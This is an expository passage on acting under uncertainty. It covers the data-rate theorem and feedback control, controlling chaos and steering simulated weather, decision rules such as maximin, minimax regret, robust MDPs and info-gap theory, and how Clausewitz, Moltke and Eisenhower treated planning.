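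a × L / 2^R.

This shrinks only if 2^R is greater than a, or R > log₂ a. A system with several growing errors needs

R > Σ log₂ |aᵢ|

bits per step, where the sum covers every growth factor aᵢ larger than 1 in size. Errors that shrink unaided need no bits. This is the *data-rate theorem*. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with one of its more general forms, and Nair and Evans, among others, with a version for systems subject to random disturbances.

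In the pinball calculation, errors grow at least fivefold at each bounce. At fivefold growth, a player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need more than log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information about its position per bounce to keep the errors bounded. Seven bits every three bounces are just enough, since 2^7 is 128 and 5^3 is 125. More bits give tighter control. If random bumps shift the ball within a range of width w at each bounce, the player's uncertainty just before each message settles at about 2.7w with three bits per bounce and 1.5w with four.

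The same arithmetic explains why an agent can steer a system that it can't predict far ahead. To predict the ball's position after 100 bounces to within 2 centimetres, an observer would have to know its starting position to within 0.02 / 5^100 metres, or about 10^-72 metres. That takes 232 more bits than the answer contains, and all of them have to come from the first measurement. The player who nudges the ball also needs about 232 bits over 100 bounces, but collects them 2.3 at a time, from measurements that an ordinary camera could make. The player can therefore keep steering the ball even though the limited accuracy of any single measurement prevents prediction beyond about 12 bounces.

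No controller, however intelligent, can manage with less information than the theorem requires. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) extends this kind of limit to sensors by showing how to calculate the most information a noisy sensor could provide. If that is too little, no controller using the sensor can succeed.

A channel that carries enough bits on average may still fail to keep a system stable if messages get lost. Suppose half of the pole-balancer's readings are lost at random. The chance of losing n in a row is 1/2^n, but in that time the square of the lean grows by a factor of 4^n, so the average squared lean has no upper limit. This happens even if every reading that arrives is perfect. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* works out the stricter condition that an unreliable channel has to meet.

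### Controlling chaos with small pushes

In a chaotic system, deliberate pushes grow just as errors do, and Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed how to exploit this in *Controlling Chaos* (1990). As *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains, a chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating paths that it could follow forever if undisturbed. Each path is unstable, so the system soon leaves it, but it eventually passes close by again. The method is to wait until the system comes near a chosen path, then make a small adjustment on each round to push it back towards that path.

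Suppose a population x, measured as a share of the most its habitat can hold, changes each year to 3.9 × x × (1 − x). It fluctuates chaotically, but if it were exactly 0.7436 it would stay there. If it were only close, the gap would grow by a factor of about 1.9 each year. A warden who wants to hold the population at 0.7436 can alter the growth rate, 3.9, slightly each year. When the population happens to reach 0.7486, it is 0.005 too high, and if left alone it would be 0.0096 too low the next year. Raising the growth rate to 3.95 for that year leaves it only 0.0002 too low, and later adjustments can be much smaller. The warden may have to wait a century or so for the population to come that close, and halving the largest adjustment allowed would roughly double the wait.

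The method of Ott and colleagues needs one adjustable setting and measurements of the system's past behaviour, which the controller uses to work out how the system moves without knowing its equations. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* lists successes with a magnetic ribbon, an electrical circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and a chemical reaction. All are small laboratory systems that pass the same points again and again. *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos* reports that the method is hard to apply to very fast systems, because a computer has to analyse every cycle, and that noise can occasionally throw the system far from its path. The method can also hold the system only on paths that its own dynamics already allow.

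### Steering simulated weather

In 1963, Lorenz published a set of three equations whose solution circles within one of two regions, the "wings" of a butterfly shape, and switches between them at irregular times. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried to steer the solution so that it stayed in one wing.

The controller received noisy measurements of all three variables about nine times per circuit and used them to produce three forecasts. If the system switched wings in any forecast, the controller pushed it slightly at each of the next seven steps, in a direction calculated from the difference between a forecast with a switch and one without. With pushes about 5% as large as the system's normal movement in one step, these four-circuit forecasts were enough to keep the system in its wing for the full 8,000 steps, or over 100 circuits,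 in 39 of 40 runs.

The pushes had to be the right size and in the right direction, and random pushes did little. Pushes less than half as large succeeded in 2 of 40 runs. Pushes ten times as large succeeded in only 21, partly because the controller also pushed after false alarms, and large pushes then did harm. A switch takes about 2.3 circuits to develop, so forecasts shorter than two and a half circuits rarely gave enough warning. The controller therefore still had to predict, but only far enough ahead to act.

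Miyoshi and Sun gave the controller the exact equations of the system and let every push take effect immediately and exactly as ordered. But pushing a single variable, z, was enough to steer the system, even though measuring only z is not enough to track it. Miyoshi (2026), in *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect*, calls this an apparent paradox because estimating a system's state and steering it are mathematically dual problems.

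In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (2023), Sun, Miyoshi and Richard used small pushes to prevent extreme events in another simplified system. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), Sawada, Minamide and colleagues applied a related method to an idealised storm in a detailed weather model. Every hour for three days, the controller made a one-hour forecast and chose where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. According to the University of Tokyo (2026), this raised the pressure at the storm's centre by about 3 hectopascals and reduced its strongest winds by around 5 metres a second.

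The simulated sensors measured wind, temperature and humidity at about a million points every hour, far beyond any existing network, and the controller used the same model that produced the storm. The interventions were also large. Sawada and colleagues give 1,000 square kilometres as a rough upper limit for each one. Removing half a gram of vapour per kilogram of air from the lowest 500 metres across that area means removing nearly 300,000 tonnes of water, and the next hour's target might be somewhere else. The most concentrated of six versions failed to weaken the storm, and Sawada and colleagues did not measure how often the others would succeed. Kuroki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Kalman-guided model predictive path integral control*, still describe influencing extreme weather as far from operational practice.

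People often credit the mathematician John von Neumann with a bolder claim: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." A University of St Andrews quotations page lists it as his. Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces the wording to *Infinite in All Directions*, where the physicist Freeman Dyson recalled a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950 about computers and the weather. The words are Dyson's, and the claim is a conjecture. Laboratory work on chaos supports it for small systems that are easy to measure and adjust. Simulations suggest that small pushes could have large effects on the atmosphere, but nobody has shown that we could measure enough of it or push in the right places.

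### Where feedback fails

The pole-balancer succeeds because its readings are prompt and accurate and its pushes are always strong enough. If each reading arrives five steps late, the machine has to predict how the pole moves during those steps, and the lean can reach 0.64 degrees instead of 0.02. With a ten-step delay, it can reach 20 degrees.

Acting on delayed feedback can cause swings in a system that would otherwise stay still. Suppose a depot has had ten surplus crates for several weeks, and each week its manager starts correcting the stock by the full surplus shown in a count two weeks old. The surplus goes from 10 to 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30 and 40 in successive weeks. A cleverer manager would avoid these swings by accounting for the corrections made since the count. Cleverness helps less with the pole, because the error in the old reading keeps doubling during the delay.

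Misleading results are harder to deal with, since a controller responds to a false reading as it would to a true one. An agency that judges its drivers by reported deliveries may get more reports without more medicine arriving. Sometimes the measurement is accurate but doesn't show what the action achieved. Sawada and colleagues recount that Project STORMFURY, which ran from 1962 to 1981, never confirmed that seeding clouds reliably weakened tropical cyclones. A seeded storm might have weakened anyway, and there is no unseeded copy to compare it with.

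An agent may also know exactly what is wrong but be too weak to correct it. If no push can move the pole by more than 0.1 degrees, a lean above 0.2 degrees cannot be corrected. A lean of 0.21 degrees grows to 0.22, then 0.24, 0.28 and 0.36, even with the strongest push before each doubling. A better forecast would help here because the machine could push earlier, while the lean was still small.

Opponents can cause any of these failures on purpose. An opponent who blinds the pole-balancer for ten steps can bring the pole down. One who has worked out the agent's policy can exploit it, for example by setting off an alarm at one gate to draw the guards away from another. Frequent observation still helps, but only if the agent can tell which observations the opponent has arranged.

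Some actions can't be undone, so feedback comes too late to correct them. A driver can turn back from a closed pass but can't restore medicine that has spoiled on the way, so the decision to set out has to rest on a forecast. This is one reason to keep options open. An agent can sometimes get feedback by trying an irreversible action on a small scale first, such as sending one crate by a new route before sending the whole stock. This works only if the results of the small trial carry over to the full-scale action.

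An agent that can make corrections during an attempt still needs a policy for making them, and people usually develop such policies through repeated trials. Miyoshi and Sun tested 378 combinations of settings, with 40 runs of each. One size of push worked in 39 of 40 runs, and another worked in only two. Anyone steering the real atmosphere through a particular storm would get one run, and would have to choose the size of the pushes without knowing which sizes work reliably.

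## Decision rules for choosing a plan when probabilities are unreliable

An agent that gets only one attempt has to choose by comparing forecasts. The usual method is to compare expected values, which requires a probability for every possible future. Suppose the relief agency must decide in autumn how to supply the far towns until spring. Under Plan A, it sends everything over the pass. Under Plan B, it splits the loads between the pass and the valley road. Under Plan C, it pays a haulier to deliver a fixed, modest amount whatever the weather. The payoffs below are utilities, and a negative payoff is worse than sending nothing.

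| | Mild winter (0.6) | Average winter (0.3) | Severe winter (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 20 | −60 | 60 |
| Plan B | 60 | 50 | 10 | 52 |
| Plan C | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Plan A has the highest expected value. But if the agency moves 0.1 of probability from a mild winter to a severe one, A falls to 44 and B only to 47, so B is better. A shift of about 0.07 makes the two equal. If the agency's 0.1 probability of a severe winter comes from 3 severe winters in the last 30, the true chance could easily be from 2% to 27%, so there are too few records to show which plan is better. A's estimate is also likely to be too high because of the optimizer's curse.

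### Maximin and minimax regret

The simplest rule that does not use probabilities is *maximin*, which chooses the plan whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are −60 for A, 10 for B and 35 for C, so maximin selects C.

The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of decisions around this idea, using losses instead of payoffs. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he recommended the rule as generally reasonable when prior probabilities don't exist or the experimenter doesn't know them. He treated the choice as a game in which nature picks the future and gains whatever the agent loses.

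An obvious objection to maximin is that it is too pessimistic, because the weather isn't an opponent trying to defeat the agency. Wald proved that, under weak conditions, a maximin choice also has the highest expected value under the least favourable set of probabilities. In the example, if average winters keep their 0.3, C has the highest expected value only when the chance of a severe winter is above 44%, which the agency's records make very unlikely. Maximin also ignores everything except the worst case. If B scored 1,000 in mild and average winters and 34 in severe ones, the rule would still select C, which scores one point more in severe winters. Maximin is easier to defend when an opponent really does choose what happens, or when the worst outcome would put an end to the agency.

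*Minimax regret* compares each plan's payoff with the best payoff any plan could have achieved in the same future. In a mild winter, A yields 100 and B yields 60, so an agency that chose B would have a regret of 40. The rule selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Regret | Mild | Average | Severe | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 30 | 95 | 95 |
| Plan B | 40 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
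| Plan C | 65 | 15 | 0 | 65 |

This rule selects B. It is less pessimistic than maximin because a severe winter counts against a plan only to the extent that another plan would have done better.

The main defect of minimax regret is that adding a plan the rule rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the agency also considers plan D, which has a payoff of 0 in mild and average winters and 80 in severe ones. D's largest regret is 100, so the agency rejects it. But D raises the best possible payoff in a severe winter from 35 to 80, which increases B's largest regret to 70 and leaves C's at 65. The agency now prefers C to B, although the payoffs of both are unchanged. A defender can reply that D shows how much the agency could have achieved in a severe winter, which is what regret measures. That reply is reasonable if D is a serious option, but the rule also lets whoever draws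 up the list of plans steer the decision.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) credit minimax regret to Leonard Savage's 1954 book. But in the preface to the 1972 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of his day. He thought a rational agent always has personal probabilities, however vague, and should use them.

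### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people and organisations usually set a standard, examine options one at a time and take the first that meets it, rather than looking for the best option. He called this *satisficing*. If the agency requires a plan that never does worse than sending nothing, and examines the plans in alphabetical order, it rejects A, accepts B and never looks at C.

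Critics object that the standard is arbitrary, and that settling for less than the best is irrational when the best is available. But finding the best has a cost. Suppose each new plan takes 2 points' worth of effort to work out, and may turn out to be worth anything from 0 to 100 with equal chance. If the best plan so far is worth t, examining another improves on it by an average of

(100 − t)² / 200.

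This is more than 2 only while t is below 80. Once the effort of searching is counted, the best rule here is therefore a form of satisficing, which is to accept the first plan worth at least 80. This takes five attempts on average.

To calculate that standard, however, the agency had to know how good plans tend to be. According to Simon, agents that don't know this adjust the standard as they go, raising it when good options are easy to find and lowering it when nothing qualifies. This procedure is workable but doesn't guarantee how close the result will be to the best.

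### Sets of probabilities

The agency is not completely ignorant of the weather, so it seems wasteful to throw its records away as maximin does. It could instead consider every set of probabilities that fits the records, calculate each plan's expected value under all of them, and judge the plan by the lowest. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this *maxmin expected utility* and write it as

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

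where f is the plan, u is its utility and C is the set of probability distributions that the agent takes seriously.

An experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961 motivates the rule of judging each option by its worst case. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. A second urn holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People who stand to win $100 tend to prefer betting on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn can explain this. Preferring the first urn for black implies that black has a chance below one half in the second urn, and preferring it for red implies the same for red, but the two chances must add up to one. A person who thinks the second urn might hold anywhere from 40 to 60 black balls, and who judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff, values either bet on that urn at $40 and either bet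 on the first urn at $50.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent follows this rule if and only if its preferences satisfy five conditions. Three are standard: the agent can rank all options consistently, its preferences have no sudden jumps, and it never prefers an option that is worse in every future. The fourth, uncertainty aversion, is that an agent indifferent between two bets likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one, because the mixture can hedge. For example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second urn gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The fifth condition weakens the standard assumption that mixing each of two options with the same third option never changes their ranking. It requires this only when the third option pays the same in every future, since such an option can't serve as a hedge.

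In the winter example, suppose the agency allows for a shift of up to x in probability from a mild winter to a severe one. The lowest expected values are then 60 − 160x for A, 52 − 50x for B and 35 for C.

| Largest shift the agency allows for | Plan selected |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.07 | A |
| 0.07 to 0.34 | B |
| More than 0.34 | C |

The rule therefore agrees with expected value when the agency trusts its probabilities and with maximin when it hardly trusts them at all.

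An agency that can't name one probability may be no better able to name the exact limits of a range. Here it doesn't have to decide exactly how unreliable its records are, because the table shows that B is the choice for any limit from 0.07 to 0.34. The theorem offers only a partial answer to the difficulty. The preferences of anyone who satisfies its conditions, and isn't indifferent to everything, determine a single set C. That helps to describe people who already know what they prefer, but not to advise someone who doesn't.

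### Robust policies over many steps

In a Markov decision process, which models a problem with many steps, the probabilities are usually estimates. A *robust Markov decision process* replaces each estimate with a set of possible values, and the planner chooses the policy whose worst-case result across those values is best. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) credits the central results to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who published separately in 2005.

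Dynamic programming still works, with one change. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives the equation for the value V of a state s in this form:

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ × min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) }.

Here R is the immediate reward for action a, γ is a discount factor below 1, and U(s, a) is the set of probabilities that might govern what happens next. The equation differs from the ordinary one only in the "min", which selects the worst probabilities in the set. A program can start from any guess at the values and apply the equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to the equation's only solution.

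Suppose the agency's lorry earns 10 a week on a rough road or 6 on a smooth one, and that a breakdown puts it out of use for good. Each week's earnings count for 5% less than the previous week's. The agency estimates the weekly risk of a breakdown at 5% on the rough road, but it could be as high as 15%. The estimate for the smooth road is 2%, and the upper limit is 3%.

| | Value if the estimates are right | Value in the worst case |
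|---|---|---|
| Rough road | 103 | 52 |
| Smooth road | 87 | 76 |

An ordinary planner takes the rough road and a robust planner the smooth one.

The equation depends on an assumption called *rectangularity*. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) defines it as nature choosing the worst probabilities independently for each state and action. A looser version makes the choice separately for each state, so the probabilities for different actions in the same state may be linked. Without such independence, the minimum can't be worked out one step at a time, and *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* reports that the general problem is intractable. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an equation of this kind works for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor only if the sets of probabilities are rectangular.

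Assuming independence can make the planner too cautious, because it ignores hedges between steps. Suppose the chance of snow on the pass is the same every week but unknown, somewhere between 20% and 40%. One week the agency sends a lorry, which earns 100 if the pass is clear. The next week it sends a sledge, which earns 100 if there is snow. Together the two trips earn 100 on average, whatever the chance of snow. A planner that assumes independence takes the worst case for each trip separately, a 40% chance of snow for the lorry and 20% for the sledge, and values the pair at 60 + 20 = 80.

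### What protection costs

The robust planner gives up about 15% of the lorry's value if the original estimates were right. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim called such a sacrifice the "price of robustness" in a 2004 paper, and showed that a small one often provides most of the protection. In their method, the planner sets a "budget" for how many quantities may take their worst values at once, rather than assuming that all of them will. The planner then finds the best plan that still works under any combination within that budget.

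Suppose a lorry can carry 1,000 kilograms, and each crate should weigh 10 kilograms but is equally likely to weigh 8 or 12. The number of crates the agency may load depends on how many it assumes will weigh 12 kilograms, with the rest counted as 10.

| Heavy crates planned for | Crates loaded | Chance of overloading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 46% |
| 10 | 98 | 13% |
| 20 | 96 | 1.6% |
| 30 | 94 | Under 0.1% |
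| All | 83 | None |

The agency removes nearly all of the risk by leaving the first six crates behind. Leaving another 11 behind removes a risk of less than one in a thousand.

These odds assume that the crates' weights are independent. If one supplier packed them all using a faulty scale, they are either all heavy or all light, and a lorry with 94 crates has an even chance of being overloaded, so the agency has to plan for every crate being heavy. A planner therefore needs to know whether the errors share a cause before choosing a low level of protection, and this is often harder to find out than the size of the errors.

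### Robust decision making

The rules so far require somebody to list the possible futures and say how well each plan would do in each one. Under *deep uncertainty*, people don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities and perhaps even the possible outcomes. *Robust decision making* is a procedure for such cases from RAND, an American policy research institute. Lempert and Popper date it to the early 1990s, when they were working on climate change and on eastern European countries' transition to market economies, and their colleague Steve Bankes was studying how imperfect computer models could still inform decisions. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) replaces the question of what the long-term future will bring with the question of which actions today would serve long-term interests across many futures.

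Suppose the agency must store medicine in a remote town before winter closes the pass, and can afford 200 crates. It first agrees on a goal and on what is uncertain. The goal is that the town should never run out while the pass is closed. The town may use 1 to 10 crates a day, and the pass may stay closed for 1 to 40 days.

A computer then tries the plan in all 400 combinations. The stock lasts in 328 of them and runs out in 72.

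Next the computer searches for a simple description of the failures. In every failure, the town uses at least 6 crates a day and the pass is closed for at least 21 days. The plan fails in 72 of the 100 combinations in that range. The agency now knows which scenario to worry about without anyone having to estimate how likely it is.

People then revise the plan, often by turning it into a policy. Here, the policy is that an aircraft will bring another 100 crates if the town is using 6 or more crates a day and the pass is still closed on day 15. When the computer repeats the test, the policy fails in only 20 combinations, all with at least 8 crates a day and a closure of at least 31 days. The agency can repeat the revision and the test as often as it likes. Lempert and Popper describe this as people proposing strategies and the computer challenging them.

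The final step still uses probabilities, but it only requires judging whether a probability is above a threshold. If enough extra stock to cover the last 20 cases lowers the score by 10 points and running out lowers it by 500, the extra stock is worth buying when the chance of those cases is above 2%. People who disagree about the exact chance may still agree on whether it is above 2%.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts robust decision making with planning for a single best-estimate future. According to *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019), the method combines decision analysis, scenarios, exploratory computer models and assumption-based planning, which comes from military work. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies it to choosing a mix of munitions.

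The 400 combinations are not equally likely, so succeeding in 380 of them does not give the policy a 95% chance of success. Testing closures of up to 80 days would lower the share of successes for the same policy. All 400 runs also use the same model, in which the town uses medicine at a constant rate, so none of them tests what would happen if an epidemic broke out halfway through. The procedure lets critics see and change these assumptions, which a single best estimate tends not to do, but it tests only the futures that somebody has thought of or that the model can generate.

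### Keeping options open

The aircraft improves the agency's chances because the decision to call it can wait until day 15. Jonathan Rosenhead, an operational researcher, proposed a measure of this kind of flexibility. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Robustness Analysis* defines the robustness of a first decision as

acceptable options still open at the planning horizon / all acceptable options at that horizon.

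Suppose eight arrangements would be acceptable next winter. Renting a depot in the valley leaves six of them possible, so it scores 0.75. Buying one at the foot of the pass leaves the other two, so it scores 0.25. The calculation needs no probabilities, but it treats all acceptable options as equally good, and the scores depend on how finely the agency divides them. If it counted four versions of each arrangement that buying allows, buying would leave eight options open and renting still six. Rosenhead meant such scores to prompt discussion, not to be followed mechanically.

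With probabilities, an agency can calculate the value of waiting. If it could choose among plans A, B and C after learning what the winter would be like, it would receive 100, 50 or 35, which averages 78.5 with the original probabilities. This is 18.5 more than plan A's expected value, so the agency should be willing to give up to 18.5 to wait. After the shift of 0.1 towards a severe winter, waiting is worth 72 − 47 = 25.

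The other rules give very different answers. Under minimax regret, waiting is worth up to 40, because it replaces B's largest regret with a known loss. Under maximin, waiting is worth nothing, because the worst result after waiting is 35, which plan C already guarantees. A rule under which learning what the winter will be like is worth nothing is a poor guide for an agent that can learn, and this seems a more serious fault than pessimism.

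### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim's *info-gap theory* measures how wrong a best estimate can be before a plan fails. The analyst sets a required payoff, then draws regions U(α, û) around the estimate û that grow as the error α grows. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), on the website of the theory's main critic, Moshe Sniedovich, gives the two conditions on these regions: the region contains only the estimate when α = 0, and each larger region contains the smaller ones. A plan's robustness is the largest α for which the plan achieves the required payoff everywhere in the region.

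In the winter example, the estimated probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is the largest amount of probability that might shift from a mild winter to a severe one.

| Required expected value | Error that A tolerates | Error that B tolerates | Error that C tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.03 | Fails at the estimate | Fails at the estimate |
| 40 | 0.125 | 0.24 | Fails at the estimate |
| 35 | 0.16 | 0.34 | Any |

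The method selects A, B or C depending on how much the agency demands. The table shows how much safety the agency gives up by demanding more.

In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, Sniedovich argues that info-gap's measure of robustness is a simple case of Wald's maximin and is identical to the "radius of stability", a much older idea. He also argues that the measure is local, so it can't deal with the severe uncertainty for which its supporters recommend it.

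Suppose the agency's best guess is that the pass will close for 20 days, but anything from 0 to 90 is possible. One plan works only for closures of 10 to 30 days. Another works for every length except 25, 26 and 27 days. The first plan tolerates an error of 10 days in either direction and the second an error of only 4, so the first ranks higher under info-gap theory, even though it works for only 21 of the 91 possible lengths and the second works for 88.

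Supporters reply that maximin needs a known worst case, whereas info-gap analysis doesn't require anyone to say how large the error could be. This is a real difference in how people use the two methods, but they are still mathematically equivalent, and the criticism that info-gap analysis is local still applies. Info-gap theory makes sense when an estimate is probably roughly right, as an estimate of a crate's weight might be. When the estimate is little better than a guess, it is safer to test plans across the whole range of possible values, as robust decision making does.

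### Distant consequences

All of these rules compare plans over a limited period, such as one winter. Some philosophers doubt that such comparisons mean much, because the later effects of any action may be far larger than those an agent can foresee. James Lenman made this argument in 2000 against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) gives the argument as follows. Many actions, often even trivial ones, affect which people will be born. Delaying a driver by an hour, for example, may change when the driver conceives a child, and so which child is born. That child's actions and descendants then affect others without any foreseeable end. The foreseeable consequences of most actions are therefore tiny compared with the unforeseeable ones, and the agent has no clue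 which action is better.

The usual reply distinguishes what will happen from what an agent should expect. Suppose one plan saves one more life this winter than another, and the difference between their unknown later effects averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives. The chance that the first plan turns out better overall is about 50.04%, but its expected advantage is still one life, because the agent has no reason to think that the later effects favour either plan. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, argues that baseless speculation about later effects gives no reason to revise the estimate of one life saved.

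In *Cluelessness*, Greaves accepts this reply for what she calls simple cases, where any story about distant harm from one action is matched by an equally plausible story about the other. She thinks complex cases are harder because an agent has real reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. For example, paving the road over the pass would bring doctors and trade to the far towns, but it might also draw families to settle below avalanche slopes. These considerations don't mirror each other, so the agency can't assume they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than Greaves believes.

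Other replies defend consequentialism without helping anyone choose a plan. In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Dorsey (2012) holds that the argument should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in an external world. There may be a fact about which plan is best even if nobody can know it. Greaves points out in lecture slides that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so rejecting consequentialism doesn't remove the difficulty.

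In complex cases, the best plan can depend on the decision rule. Suppose experts agree that the paved road would save one life in its first winter, but their estimates of its expected later effect range from 50 lives lost to 70 saved. Under maxmin expected utility, the agency should leave the road as it is, because the lowest estimate for paving is a net loss of 49 lives. Under minimax regret, it should pave the road, because the largest regret is 49 lives for paving and 71 for not paving. The agency might do better to lay gravel first and see who moves in, though that helps only with effects that appear while it can still close the road.

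## How military writing treats plans that must survive surprise

An army can seldom test its plan on a small scale, and its opponent wants the plan to fail. Military writers have therefore thought hard about plans that go wrong, although they argue mostly from cases rather than measurements. Later readers have shortened the best-known passages into slogans against planning that leave out the writers' conclusions.

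### Clausewitz on friction

Carl von Clausewitz was a Prussian officer who had fought against Napoleon. In *On War*, which his widow began to publish in 1832, he wrote, "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He added that to people who have never seen war, the knowledge it requires looks so plain that the easiest problem in higher mathematics seems more impressive.

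Clausewitz used the word *friction* for what makes simple things difficult. His example is a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey in a few hours on a good road. He finds no fresh horses at the next station, then hilly country and a dark night, and he arrives very late. These troubles are ordinary, but nobody could have listed in advance the ones he would meet. An army meets far more of them because any one of the hundreds of men in a battalion can cause a delay.

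Suppose a general needs ten columns of troops to reach a battlefield by noon, and each has a 90% chance of being on time. If the plan requires all ten, it works 35% of the time. If eight are enough, it works 93% of the time. The general can gain this much without predicting which columns will be late. The gain is smaller if the delays have a common cause, such as rain that turns every road to mud.

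Clausewitz treats poor information as a separate problem. He writes that most reports in war are doubtful, many are false, and fear makes people believe bad news. Better scouting would reduce the false reports, but a general who knew exactly where the enemy was could still have his own columns arrive late. Clausewitz also gives chance a large role in war, which he compares to a game of cards.

Clausewitz still sees a use for planning. The last book of *On War* is about war plans, and in it he insists that nobody should start a war without being clear about what they mean to achieve and how. He says a general must know about friction in order to overcome it where possible and avoid expecting precision that it makes impossible. He thinks only experience of war reduces friction, and that peacetime exercises are a weak substitute.

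### Moltke and the first battle

"No plan survives contact with the enemy" paraphrases Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian General Staff for three decades from 1857. In his essay "On Strategy" (1871), excerpted in translation on the quotation site WIST, Moltke wrote that a commander cannot plan "with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main hostile force". This claim is narrower than the slogan because it covers only contact with the main force, which excludes a skirmish with a patrol. It also rules out only certainty, so a plan that reaches past the first battle may still be a good guess.

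Moltke's reason is that victory or defeat changes the situation so much that nobody can see beyond it, so the commander has to make new decisions based on the result. The first battle is in effect a forecast horizon set by an event rather than a length of time. Moltke made the same point in a letter to the British writer Spenser Wilkinson, saying that the plan of campaign changes after the first great collision. Wilkinson printed the letter in *The Brain of an Army* in 1895.

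Moltke planned everything before that collision in great detail. In the same essay, he warns that an army can hardly correct a mistake in its first deployment during the whole campaign, but adds that a staff can work out the deployment long beforehand and count on the result. According to Ohls's Naval War College paper *The Operational Leadership of Helmuth von Moltke* (1994), Prussia first used railways as the main means of mobilising in 1859, and Moltke used the problems that arose to improve his procedures. By 1870, trains could carry over 400,000 men to the French frontier in less than three weeks.

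Moltke held that after the first battle, a commander should keep the goal in view and choose the means as events unfold. He called strategy "a system of expedients" (Quotewise translation) and thought that only laymen believe a campaign carries out one idea worked out in every detail from the start. His method was thus mostly open-loop up to the first battle and closed-loop afterwards.

Correcting course is hard when an army is too large for one person to direct. In the war of 1859 between Austria and France, each side had field forces of nearly 200,000 men, and at the battle of Solferino both high commands failed to coordinate them. Ohls reports that Moltke noticed subordinate commanders did well when their orders were clear but generally stopped and waited when orders were missing or contradictory. Moltke came to favour orders that explain the aim and let the subordinate commander choose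 the method.

Daniel Hughes writes in his introduction to *Moltke on the Art of War* that Moltke wanted commanders to order as little as possible, and only what could be done. Hughes adds that both Moltke and Clausewitz preferred a quick decision to a long search for the ideal one, which is close to what Simon later called satisficing.

This freedom sometimes led to battles that Moltke didn't want. In August 1870 General von Steinmetz took his army across the path of a neighbouring one, and one of his divisions then attacked a strong French position at Spicheren. Other Prussian commanders heard the guns, marched towards them without orders and rescued the attack. Independent action had both caused the mistake and repaired it, but the Prussians suffered more casualties than the French.

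### Eisenhower's maps

President Dwight Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied forces in western Europe in the Second World War, said that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". In the text on the Eisenhower Library site, dated 14 November 1957, he calls this a statement he "heard long ago in the Army". He was speaking to the National Defense Executive Reserve, civilians who trained to take over government posts in a national emergency.

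The remark ended a story that Necessary Facts' *the next hurricane harvey* (2018) reproduces. Before the United States entered the First World War, the army's staff college at Leavenworth used maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne for its exercises. Reformers thought this was silly and replaced them with maps of places where they thought the army might actually fight, including Leavenworth and Gettysburg. About two years later, the army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne.

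The reformers' forecast was reasonable but wrong. The error did limited harm, because an officer who has learned to move a division along the roads of Pennsylvania can also do it in France. But the story is awkward support for the slogan, because officers who had kept the old maps would have been better prepared, if only by luck.

Eisenhower went on to say that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it won't happen the way anyone has planned. *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning is Everything* (Shtar) quotes the next lines, in which he told his listeners to throw their plans out of the window and start again, but added that people who haven't been planning can't start to work, "intelligently at least". Planning keeps people familiar with the kind of problem they may have to solve. According to WIST (2010), Richard Nixon, his vice-president, later quoted him as having found plans useless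 "in preparing for battle", which extends the remark to all fighting and not just emergencies.

Eisenhower's own career shows that this wider version is too strong. The Normandy landings of June 1944 used thousands of ships and brought over 150,000 men to France by sea and air on the first day. Nobody could have improvised the loading and timetable. When forecasters warned of a storm, Eisenhower postponed the landings by a day and then used the plan he had. After the landings, events soon departed from the plan, which is roughly the pattern Moltke described. British planners hoped to take the city of Caen on the first day, but the fighting for it lasted more than a month.

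### What doctrine prepares in advance

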